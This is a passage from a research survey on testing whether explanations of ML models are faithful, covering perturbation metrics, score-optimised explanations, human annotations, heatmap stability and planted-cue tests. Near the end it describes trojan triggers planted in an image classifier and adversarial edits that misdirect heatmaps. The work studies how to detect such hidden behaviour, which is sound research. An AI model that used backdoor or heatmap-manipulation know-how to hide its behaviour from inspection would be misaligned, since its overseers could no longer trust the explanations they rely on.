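| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Checking gradients against leave-one-out would show complete agreement that no feature matters, and checking integrated gradients against Shapley values would show complete agreement that two features matter equally. All four calculations are correct. Gradients and leave-one-out measure what happens when one feature changes and the others stay as they are, while integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the whole rise from the baseline output to the actual output among the features.

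This weakens Jain and Wallace's reply about noise. The agreement between gradients and leave-one-out suggests that low tau values were not all noise, but it is not evidence that either ranking is right, because both methods change one word at a time and can miss words that duplicate each other.

### A perturbation score is also an attribution method

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that perturbation tests are circular, even though they compare an explanation with the model's behaviour and not with another explanation. If the tester deletes only one word, the perturbation metric AOPC equals that word's leave-one-out score. In their view, the test therefore measures how closely one attribution method resembles another.

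They tested this on a BERT model, another transformer, that classified film-review sentences. They chose three attribution methods that alter the input in different ways:

- Leave-one-out deletes the word.
- Marg replaces the word with likely substitutes and averages the results, using a language model to judge which substitutes are likely.
- HEDGE keeps a word or phrase, replaces the rest of the sentence with padding (a filler symbol), and measures how far the prediction is from the point where it would switch class.

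They then scored all three methods while varying how the test altered the sentence. Besides AOPC, they used the area under the curve (AUC) of the model's probability as they changed more words. For deletion and replacement, a small area means the probability fell quickly. For padding, Ju and colleagues altered the words the method had ranked as unimportant and counted higher values as better on both scores.

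| How the test alters the sentence | Score | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete important words | AOPC (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 | Leave-one-out |
| Delete important words | AUC (lower is better) | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 | Leave-one-out |
| Replace important words | AOPC (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 | Marg |
| Replace important words | AUC (lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 | Marg |
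| Pad unimportant words | AOPC (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 | HEDGE |
| Pad unimportant words | AUC (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 | HEDGE |

Each method scored highest when the test altered sentences in the way most like its own. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to rank attribution methods, since a developer could choose the alteration that suits a new method. HEDGE's developers do not seem to have done this, since their paper used AOPC with deletion, on which HEDGE came last here.

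The experiment covers one model and one dataset, and Marg's lead on AOPC was small. Unlike the other tests, the padding test alters the unimportant words, and it also uses a different filler. It is closer to sufficiency, while the deletion test is closer to comprehensiveness, so HEDGE may have won partly because the two scores measure different things.

Ju and colleagues are right that a perturbation score is an attribution method, but it may still be a better reference than some others. If a tester deletes "good" and the model's probability falls by 0.3, the fall is a fact about the model, and an explanation that predicted it got something right. The test can't show that the explanation would also predict the effect of replacing "good" with another word, or that deletion is the right alteration for the purpose.

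### Explanations optimised for the score

If a score measures the quality of an explanation, a computer could search for the explanation with the best score. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why researchers instead invent attribution methods and then score them. Leave-one-out ranks words by the effect of removing each one by itself, so it is already known to get the best possible result on two such scores. One is whether removing the top-ranked word changes the model's decision. The other is the rank correlation between the importance scores and the effects of removing each word by itself.

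Comprehensiveness and sufficiency need a search. They depend only on the order of the words, but a sentence of 19 words, the average in Zhou and Shah's data, has about 10^17 possible orders. They used beam search, which builds the ranking from the top. The computer tries every word in first place and keeps the 100 partial rankings with the best scores so far. It then tries every remaining word in second place, again keeps the best 100, and continues until it has ranked every word. The target was comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, each averaged over every number of words removed or kept. Here are some of the results for a film-review classifier:

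| Explanation | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency (higher is better) | Decision changes when top word removed (higher is better) | Share of words removed before decision changes (lower is better) | Correlation with single-word effects (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 |
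| Random ranking | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 |

Beam search clearly beat the other methods on the score it optimised. Zhou and Shah found little sign of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. On the other scores in the table, the searched explanations did about as well as LIME overall. But all these scores involve removing words, so good results on them are weak evidence that the explanations are faithful in any broader sense.

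A harder check used models trained on data with planted cues. When the cue was a single inserted word, beam search ranked it first every time. When the cues were small substitutions throughout the text, such as "the" for "a", only 54% to 60% of beam search's top-ranked words were cues. The other methods also did poorly, but SHAP did slightly better than beam search. So beam search, which scored best on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, was not the best at finding what the model had learned to use.

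Zhou and Shah attribute the difference to whether the test has a hidden answer. A classifier does not see the correct labels when it is tested, so it cannot copy them. A perturbation test has no hidden answer, since whoever produces the explanation can run the same model on the same altered inputs and calculate the score in advance. The planted-cue test has a hidden answer, as the classifier's test does.

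Madsen's *How Do We Explain AI and Ensure the Explanation Is True?* reports results from models trained to cope with missing words. Beam search and leave-one-out scored best, which Madsen attributes to the way they make use of this training. That may be part of the reason, but both methods also measure the effects of removing words, as the test does.

### When the score defines the claim

Someone could reply that optimising for a score is fine if the score measures exactly what the explanation is meant to show. If a rationale is meant to show only that three particular words are enough for the output, then sufficiency tests that directly, and searching for the three words with the best sufficiency is a way to find the right explanation, not a case of overfitting to the metric.

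Zhou and Shah generalize this point, calling it the definition-evaluation duality. Any score can define an explanation as the one that scores best, and any explanation method can define a score as closeness to that method's output. A researcher who scored explanations by their closeness to LIME would seem to assume LIME is correct. In theory, choosing comprehensiveness is the same kind of choice, and researchers have to defend it on other grounds. Zhou and Shah suggest checking whether explanations help people with a task, such as finding a spurious cue.

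The reply succeeds for narrow claims. In the "either x1 or x2" model, a search for the single feature with the highest sufficiency score could return {x1}. That score supports the claim that x1 was enough to produce the output, but not that the output depended on x1. An optimised explanation is safe to use if the reader takes it to mean exactly what the score measures. The specification view places the same condition on any explanation.

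### Checking the scores

The scores used to evaluate explanations need testing too. One simple check is whether a random ranking of words does badly, as it should. Zhou and Shah examined a score that failed this check. To compute it, the tester puts words back into an empty sentence, from the least important to the most important, and checks whether the model's confidence rises steadily. A random ranking scored better than beam search and all five established methods, and Zhou and Shah concluded that the score has a fundamental flaw.

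Tomsett and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrow further checks from psychological testing, where the correct answers are also unknown. Psychologists check whether different raters give the same people similar results. Tomsett and colleagues treat each image as a rater and check whether a score ranks the explanation methods in the same order from one image to the next. They also check whether different scores agree about the same method. They leave out the usual check of repeating the test later, because a fixed model and a deterministic method would give the same result every time.

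A score can pass these checks and still measure the wrong thing, just as a bathroom scale that always adds five kilos gives consistent readings. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) build on this work in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* and say that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it. Reliability may not always be necessary here, though. If one method is more faithful on some images and another on others, an accurate score would rank them differently from image to image. And when testers check whether scores agree with each other, they are again using one unproven measure to validate another.

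Chan and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a more direct check called diagnosticity. Let u be a faithful explanation and v an unfaithful one. Then:

diagnosticity of a score F = the probability that F(u) > F(v)

They recommended comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which were about as diagnostic as two other scores but needed far fewer runs of the model. The score based on removing the top word did badly, with a diagnosticity below 0.1. The reason may be that most comparisons were ties, since that score is either 0 or 1 and even leave-one-out changed the model's decision only 26% of the time in Zhou and Shah's data.

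Measuring diagnosticity requires pairs of explanations in which one is known to be faithful and the other unfaithful. Without that knowledge, the tester has to make an assumption, for instance by counting an attribution method's output as faithful and a random ranking as unfaithful. This assumes less than treating the method's output as ground truth, because the method only has to be better than chance. But the choice of method can still affect the result. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) found that the diagnosticity of its "soft" version of comprehensiveness ranged from 0.514 to 0.561 depending on the attribution method. The average for ordinary comprehensiveness was 0.394. Several of the scores also ranked the attribution methods differently.

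*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) applies diagnosticity to explanations written in ordinary language and edits the model to create pairs of faithful and unfaithful explanations. For example, if a model answers that Rihanna is not a researcher because it has stored that she is a singer, an explanation that gives her another occupation is unfaithful. The edit, rather than another explanation, determines which explanation in each pair counts as faithful, so the check depends on whether the edit worked as intended.

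### When agreement is evidence

The best defence of using agreement between explanations as evidence is convergent validity, an idea from measurement theory for quantities that nobody can observe directly. If a questionnaire and a clinical interview identify the same people as anxious, psychologists take this as evidence that both measure anxiety, although neither has been proved correct. The same argument could apply to attribution methods, but only if the methods are meant to measure the same thing and their errors are independent.

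Agreement between two explanation methods is stronger evidence that they are right when their errors are independent. Suppose we use two methods to identify the word that mattered most to an output. Each is right half the time and otherwise picks one of ten wrong words at random. If their errors are independent, both are right 1/4 of the time, and both pick the same wrong word 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/40 of the time. So when they agree, they are right 10 times out of 11. If they always make the same errors, they agree every time but are right only half the time.

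Attribution methods often share parts of their procedure, so it is hard to assume they are independent. Gradients and leave-one-out, for example, both change one feature at a time. Neely and colleagues excluded comparisons between a method and its SHAP version from their averages, because similar algorithms would have inflated the agreement. Similar algorithms may also explain the strong agreement that Krishna and colleagues found within pairs of gradient methods.

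The same-target condition fails just as easily. Leave-one-out and Shapley values gave x1 different scores because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing x1 alone, while Shapley values give it a share of the total. Their disagreement is therefore not evidence of an error in either method.

Another test from measurement theory is that measures of different things should not agree. Two heatmap methods might agree closely only because both highlight the outlines of objects in every photograph, whatever the model is doing. Fresz and colleagues guard against this by arranging four images in a grid and generating an explanation for one class. A method that only follows outlines would mark all four images, while a useful one should mark the images that show the class more strongly than the others.

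Agreement between, for example, a perturbation test and an intervention on the model's internal components could count as evidence for a stated claim if both tested that claim. Someone would still need to show that the two tests do not fail on the same inputs, which requires at least some cases where the right answer is known.

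## Whether a tester may presume that the model reasons sensibly

People can mark the words or image regions they would use themselves, and these marks can look like a right answer. A tester who grades explanations against them presumes that the model uses the same evidence. Suppose an attribution method reports that a film-review classifier relies mostly on "the" and "a". Lyu and colleagues point out that the explanation may be unfaithful, or it may be faithful to a model that picked up an accidental pattern in its training data. A tester who gives the explanation a low score has assumed the first without ruling out the second.

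Testers presume that the model reasons sensibly when they expect similar inputs to get similar explanations, and when they infer from a model's high accuracy that it learned the rule its developers intended.

### Human marks as an answer key

Many comparisons with human reasoning are informal. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes a common practice of showing a few reasonable-looking examples, which may be cherry-picked. Ju and colleagues discuss a case from Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), who compared explanations of a review containing the words "used to be my favorite". Murdoch and colleagues preferred their own method because only it scored "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative, as a person would.

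Other researchers calculate a score for how well an explanation agrees with human annotations. The film-review dataset SST-2 includes people's sentiment ratings for individual words, which a tester can compare with the explanation. For images, the tester can measure how much of a heatmap falls inside an outline drawn by people around the object. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) places such localization scores under plausibility, because they compare the explanation with what people would expect.

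Jacovi and Goldberg, who want human judgement kept out of faithfulness tests, also object to tests that depend on the correct labels, because an explanation method should work on a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Suppose a classifier labels a positive review negative. The annotators marked the passages that make the review positive, so a faithful explanation of the error would probably highlight different passages and score poorly. The tester could avoid this by using only correct predictions, but would leave out the outputs that most need explaining.

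*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that human knowledge of the task is independent of the model. If one classifier reads the words of a review and another counts its exclamation marks, the human annotations are the same for both. Lyu and colleagues describe an extreme case in which someone asks people which features they would use and presents their answers as an explanation of the model. This explanation would match the human answer key perfectly, even though nobody had run the model.

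The words people mark as reasons are also not a definite answer key. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes that people disagree about which words to mark. People may not even know their own reasons. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

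### A model that often didn't need the question

Ju and colleagues tested whether a model needs the evidence that people would consider essential. They trained a BERT model on RACE, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages of text, and it answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. They then removed every question, leaving only the passage and the options. The model chose the same option as before on 64.0% of items. With four options, unrelated choices would match about 25% of the time.

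Without the question, the model kept its choice on 68.4% of the items it had originally answered correctly and 55.4% of those it had got wrong. On most of the items where its choice stayed the same, its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person could hardly answer without the question, so human annotators would presumably treat it as essential. An explanation that gave the question little importance would contradict their judgment but might still be faithful to the model.

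The experiment doesn't prove that the model ignored the question on those items. The model may have used it along with other evidence that was enough by itself, as with the review that says both "great" and "really liked it". Ju and colleagues need only the weaker conclusion that nobody can assume the model depends on the question just because people do.

### Whether users do better with the explanation

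Another kind of test involving people measures whether an explanation helps them with a task. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), for instance, compared explanations by how much they helped people answer trivia questions with a model's assistance. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such results are not evidence of faithfulness. They illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong.

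Suppose the task has two possible answers and the model is right 80% of the time. Users who always accept its answer are right just as often, but those who choose the opposite answer whenever the heatmap highlights punctuation are right every time. The system is very useful, even though every heatmap misrepresents what the model relied on.

A real system would not detect the model's errors so reliably, but Jacovi and Goldberg's argument requires only that explanations tend to look more plausible when the model is right. A heatmap that became messier as the model became less certain could help users for the same reason.

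The argument is weaker when the task is about the model itself. The invented system would fail Zhou and Shah's suggested task, finding a spurious cue that the model uses, because its highlighted words are random. Testers can also ask people to predict the model's output on new inputs. Lyu and colleagues warn that people may fail at this because they do not understand a faithful explanation, and that they find it hard to set aside their own view of the correct answer. Someone who simply answers correctly will predict the model's output whenever the model is right, so inputs that the model gets wrong probably make a better test.

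### Similar inputs, similar explanations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that an explanation should hold in the neighbourhood of an input, not only at that exact point. Let e(x) be the attribution scores for input x. Their measure of instability is:

L(x) = the largest value, over inputs x′ within distance ε of x, of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

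The bars stand for distance, so L is the most the explanation can change per unit of change in the input. A lower L means a more stable explanation. No particular value of L is right, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it to compare methods. For categorical data, where very small changes make no sense, they compared only real test cases close to each other.

All the explanation methods they tried on handwritten digits, especially LIME, were sensitive to small changes in the input. They also slightly altered a photograph of a bull mastiff. The model's probability for that breed only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient heatmap looked remarkably different.

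A correct explanation can fail this test even when the model is simple. Suppose the model outputs the larger of two numbers, x1 and x2. If both are 0 or 1, this is the "either x1 or x2" model again, but now the inputs can change gradually. The output is 1.00 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), but it depends only on x1 at the first point and only on x2 at the second, so the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The inputs are about 0.014 apart and the gradients about 1.41 apart, so L is at least 100 if ε covers both points. Both gradients are correct. An explanation that gave each feature a score of 1/2 for every input would get a perfect L of 0, although it would never show which feature the output depended on.

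### Attacks on heatmaps

The formula for L does not include the model's output. Lyu and colleagues note that later versions of the requirement apply only when the outputs are similar too. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes to an image that people could not see and that kept the label the same, but altered the heatmap as much as possible. They tested gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

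In one photograph, pixel changes chosen by a search moved the focus of the heatmap from a truck to a cloud above it. Even random pixel changes left an average overlap of less than 30% between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the change.

Ghorbani and colleagues think each gradient heatmap was correct for its own image, and they don't conclude that the methods are broken. They attribute the difference between the heatmaps to the network, whose sensitivity changes sharply between nearby inputs. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so this kind of attack would have no effect.

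They still think fragile explanations are dangerous. If a doctor uses a heatmap to decide where to take a biopsy, someone who altered the image could misdirect the doctor without changing the model's diagnosis. This is a good reason to want stable explanations, but it does not mean that testing for stability tests whether an explanation is faithful.

### Whether the model's evidence can change while its output stays the same

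Ju and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's reasoning can change between similar inputs. They could not use an attribution method to find out, because the stability test had cast doubt on those methods. Instead, they used a two-part model. The first part selected 20% of the words in a film-review sentence, and the second saw only those words, so a different selection meant that the second part used different evidence.

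They then replaced words with synonyms, searching for versions that kept the same label but changed the selection as much as possible. They found a version whose selection had no overlap with the original for 31.8% of the sentences when 10% of the words were changed, and for 50.5% when 20% were changed. They counted a synonym as the same word, so the substitutions themselves did not produce the difference.

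Because the computer searched for the worst case, these figures do not measure how often evidence changes in ordinary use. A model that has to select a few words may also be less stable than one that reads the whole sentence. "Reasoning" is ambiguous too, since the second part might apply the same rule, such as looking for praise, to different words. But a heatmap or rationale marks words, so it should change when the words the model uses change.

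The same label is weak evidence of the same reasoning, especially when there are only two labels. Ju and colleagues note that even random reasoning would give the same label half the time. Nearly identical probabilities, as in the bull mastiff example, are stronger evidence, but the reasoning could still differ. Lyu and colleagues imagine two pictures of a cat that differ only in the length of its fur. The model could recognise one by its body and the other by its ears, with similar confidence. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) nevertheless lists the consistency of rationales under small changes to the input among measures of faithfulness.

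### When stability is a fair demand

A tester can fairly demand a stable explanation where there is separate evidence that the model's reasoning is stable. In the model that outputs the larger of x1 and x2, for example, x1 determines the output at (1.0, 0.2) and at every input within 0.1 of it. An explanation that named x2 as the feature the output depends on at any of those inputs would be wrong. Running an explanation method twice on exactly the same input is an even simpler check, because any difference must come from the method.

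For ordinary networks, Ju and colleagues suggest making the model more resistant to adversarial inputs before testing explanations, or leaving out low-confidence predictions. Making the model more resistant produces a different model, so the test result may not apply to the original. Leaving out low-confidence predictions is probably not enough, since Ghorbani and colleagues changed heatmaps without significantly changing the network's confidence.

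The purpose of the explanation matters too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should include background noise that affects the model on some inputs but not others. They think it probably should if a developer is debugging the model by tracing its output back to the input. They would require an explanation to be at least as stable as the model if it is for a scientist who wants to understand the phenomenon being modelled. That requirement could exclude a faithful explanation, much as the association requirement could exclude the machine error in the blood-test example.

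### High accuracy and the intended rule

A model can score well at recognising horses without having learned what horses look like. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes such a model. The paper compares two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark with 20 object classes. One was a deep neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns across the image. Their average precision for horses, which measures how well a model ranks horse images above the rest, was almost equal, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older model.

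Layer-wise relevance propagation produced very different heatmaps for the network and the older model. For certain photographs, the network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the older model's marked the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing. The test images had it too, so researchers could not detect the shortcut from test accuracy.

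A tester who trusted the older model's accuracy and checked its heatmap against outlines of the horses would judge the heatmap unfaithful. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it by editing the images instead. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the older model classified it as a horse. The heatmap had highlighted the tag before the edits, and the edits could have shown that it was wrong.

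Lapuschkin and colleagues used boxes drawn around the objects to study the models. For each class, they divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the boxes by the average inside, and took a high ratio to mean that the model relied on the background. This presumes that the heatmap is faithful, whereas a localization score presumes that the model relies on the object. The ratio alone cannot show which presumption is wrong, so the edits are stronger evidence.

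The network that seemed sensible on horses used a shortcut on aeroplanes. It needed square images, so the researchers had padded them by repeating the edge pixels. In aeroplane photographs this usually made a plain blue strip along the border, and the network had learned to use it. People who inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes missed this. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it only when a computer grouped the heatmaps by similarity, and they confirmed that changing the border strongly affected the network's output.

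When testers plant a rule in a dataset and take a high score as proof that the model learned it, they infer the model's reasoning from its accuracy. Testers who expect a language model to mention a hint likewise presume that the model used it.

### What agreement with people can show

Ju and colleagues give some weight to agreement with people. Gradients and leave-one-out never use human annotations, so if they pick out the words that people marked, the match may reflect what the model learned. Suppose a randomly chosen word would match the annotators 10% of the time, and leave-one-out matches them 70% of the time. The model is a likely source of the extra agreement. If leave-one-out matched only 10% of the time, both of Lyu and colleagues' possibilities would remain open.

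This argument fails for a method trained on human explanations, and it can fail for one that only follows the outlines of objects. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites work by Adebayo and colleagues (2018) showing that a method explains nothing about the model if its output stays the same when the model's weights are randomised. As a check, a tester could randomise the weights, compare the method's explanations with people's again, and discount any agreement that remained.

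Even high agreement with annotators doesn't show which of two methods is more faithful. Suppose one method picks the annotators' word on 70% of inputs and another picks it on 60%, but the model relies mainly on that word on only 60%. The first method must be wrong on at least 10% of inputs, while the second could be right on all of them, so the method that agrees more with people could be the less faithful one.

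### Plausibility and use

Some researchers think plausibility should count for much more. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) calls it the most fundamental property that makes an explanation valid and says it is necessary for every purpose. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues more modestly that an explanation has to be plausible for people to understand it, and that they have to understand it before they can use it. Lyu and colleagues also want people to evaluate explanations, because the ultimate aim is for people to understand the model. They suggest that stability may matter for the same reason.

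The argument that debugging requires plausible explanations is convincing if "plausible" means easy to understand, but not if it means what people would have expected. "The model relied on the copyright tag" is easy to understand, even though a copyright tag is an absurd reason to classify an image as a horse. As with the floor-buffing filter, a developer needs to know about the absurd reason, so debugging cannot require explanations to match what people expect.

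The case for expected reasons is stronger when the user wants help with the subject rather than an explanation of the model. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that users may benefit from explanations that draw on background knowledge and familiar patterns of reasoning at the expense of algorithmic detail. It also acknowledges that an explanation can be meaningful to a user without being faithful to the model or even true. A patient might learn a good deal about a disease from such an explanation, but should not take it as the model's reason for the diagnosis.

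## Tests in which the right answer is planted

Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the copyright tag after a classifier had learned it. A tester can instead plant a tag in the training data and then check whether an explanation method points to it.

The basic test has four steps:

1. Choose a cue, such as a small watermark, and add it to the training examples so that it determines the label.
2. Train a model on the altered data.
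3. Verify that the model relies on the cue. Its accuracy should be high on new examples that contain the cue and should fall when the tester removes it.
4. Run the explanation method on new examples and check whether it ranks the cue first.

Most of the difficulty is in establishing that the model relies on the planted feature. Suppose a tester adds a watermark to every X-ray that shows cancer, and the trained model correctly classifies 99% of new X-rays watermarked in the same way. The model may rely on the watermark, the tumours or both. If it relies only on the tumours, a faithful explanation will not highlight the watermark and will therefore fail the test.

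### Making the original evidence useless

Zhou and colleagues found a fault in an earlier test that used images of dogs and birds on backgrounds that always matched the animal. Its designers assumed that a correct explanation would highlight only the background, but a model trained on those images could classify well from the background alone, the animal alone, or both.

To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues reassign the labels before they add a cue. In a dataset with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. If r is 0.5, the new labels are random and the original content doesn't help predict them. They then add the cue according to the new label, for example by putting a watermark on every positive image and on no negative ones. A model that scores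 95% must be using the watermark, unless it got lucky, and the chance of that shrinks quickly as the test set grows.

A model can also classify an image as negative because the watermark is missing. The answer key for every image is therefore the whole area that the cue could have changed, whether or not the cue is there. The score is the share of the explanation that falls inside that area:

Attr% = (sum of the absolute scores inside the area) / (sum of all absolute scores)

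If the model relies only on the cue, this should be close to 100%.

In one experiment, researchers trained 100 networks to tell apart pairs of similar bird species. Each network's data contained one of five cues: a watermark, blurring, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and the researchers used these to test gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME, SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) and GradCAM (which builds a heatmap from the network's internal filters). No method consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution in the area containing the cue. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when that area covered 40% of the image, where a random heatmap would score 40%. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, although developers most need help with cues that are hard to see.

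For text, they gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. A BiLSTM with attention classified more than 97% correctly. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention (10.3% on average over 11 training runs). In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention on average, and the uninformative ones received 12.6%.

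Models that select a rationale did much better. On the simple version, all but one of these models selected articles almost perfectly. On the harder version, they also selected some uninformative articles, which could mislead a reader about what mattered.

Zhou and colleagues also varied r, so that the original content became partly useful. The cue then has no single right score, but they used Shapley values to set a lower limit. Suppose r is 0.8 and the model is always right. Accuracy is 0.5 with no information, at most 0.8 with the original content alone, and 1 with the cue. The cue adds 0.5 if it is added first and at least 0.2 if it is added second, an average of at least 0.35. The total gain is 0.5, so the cue's share is at least 70%. Many heatmaps fell outside the permitted range, including some from SHAP. This evidence is weaker than that from the coin-flip test, because SHAP divides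 up a single output, whereas the limit comes from dividing up accuracy.

### Marker words in ordinary text

A model with a real shortcut usually learns the intended task as well. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, therefore kept the original examples and labels and added synthetic examples, which made each dataset 20% larger. Each synthetic example was a real text with new marker words inserted at random positions and a label set by the markers. They used three kinds of cue:

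- Single word: the marker #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- Word in context: #0 or #1 determines the label only if a third marker is also present.
- Ordered pair: #0 and #1 are both present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

For the two-word cues, they also added one of the markers to some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that this marker alone would not reliably predict the label.

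They trained LSTM and BERT models on short film-review sentences, full-length film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The models scored at least 99.7% on test sets in which every text contained the cue. Models trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, which shows that the label could not be predicted from the ordinary words. Learning the cue lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

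Their main score is precision. If the cue has k words, precision is the share of the explanation's top k words that belong to the cue. Here are the results for film-review sentences, with one of the better settings for integrated gradients and LIME:

| Method | LSTM: single word | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single word | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
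| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

A model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which the tester has to reduce to one score. Taking the list's length as a vector worked best for BERT, although some researchers had dismissed this method because it cannot produce negative scores. Taking the mean instead reduced precision for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46 across the datasets. This choice decided the result, so a report that "gradients" passed or failed is incomplete unless it includes how the tester computed the scores.

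The results come from a single training run of each model, so small differences in the table may not be reliable. But the difference between 0.99 and 0.29 on the same BERT model is too large to dismiss for that reason.

### Cues that the user does not know about

The people running these tests know what the explanation should highlight, but a developer looking for a bug usually does not. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a model for diagnosing knee arthritis without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. The researchers trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, using a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the planted cue.

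They checked whether a model relied on a cue by adding it to images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the cue's class, then measuring what share switched to that class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three cues.

Researchers compared heatmaps using a visual similarity score on which 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with a planted tag, gradient heatmaps from the model that relied on the tag scored 0.65 against a map that marked only the tag. Heatmaps from the normal model, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.56, so a developer could easily conclude that this model relied on it too. All the attribution methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it.

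On X-rays without the tag, gradient heatmaps from the two models had a similarity of 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal an unknown cue. The low similarity is not enough by itself to support this conclusion, since it means the heatmaps looked different. But they may have differed only because the researchers trained the models separately, and a developer with one model has no second heatmap for comparison.

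Their study of 200 people is better evidence. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median was 4 with no explanation. It was 3 with SmoothGrad, with a list of influential training images, or with TCAV, which measures a model's reliance on a concept that the user names. None of these methods led unwarned participants to clearly reject the model. When the researchers warned participants about possible cues, the median fell to 2 with TCAV but stayed at 3 with the other two methods. TCAV users may have benefited most because the warning told them which concept to check.

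Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that explanations can contain evidence of a cue that people fail to notice. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, using images of simple shapes. They also trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the model relied on the cue. Given heatmaps from models it had not seen before, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise, compared with 50% for guessing. They also showed that visual similarity is a poor score, because completely random heatmaps in an artificial example had a similarity of 0.965 to the correct ones.

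This only partly answers Adebayo and colleagues. The classifier had learned what the cue's explanations looked like from many labelled models with the same cue, and the engineer with the arthritis model has no such collection.

### Trojans

A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted association between a trigger and a wrong output. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tests whether explanation methods help people find trojans. The benchmark has 12 trojans in an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Four triggers are patches, such as a smiley face that makes the model answer "bullfrog". Four are visual styles, and four are everyday objects, such as a fork that makes it answer "cicada". The patches worked on 92% to 98% of new images and the styles on 82% to 100%, but the objects on only 31% to 43%.

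Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on images containing a patch and compared the heatmaps with the patch's location. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the model.

A developer may not have any image that contains the trigger, so the study also tested nine methods that generate images that make the model produce a chosen output. For each method, 100 people looked at the generated images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No method helped people succeed more than half the time, and none was generally successful when the trigger was a visual style.

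A correct choice is evidence that the generated image contained true information about the model. A wrong choice is harder to interpret, because people may fail to recognise what a faithful image shows. The benchmark therefore measures usefulness to people as well as faithfulness.

### Models with a known mechanism

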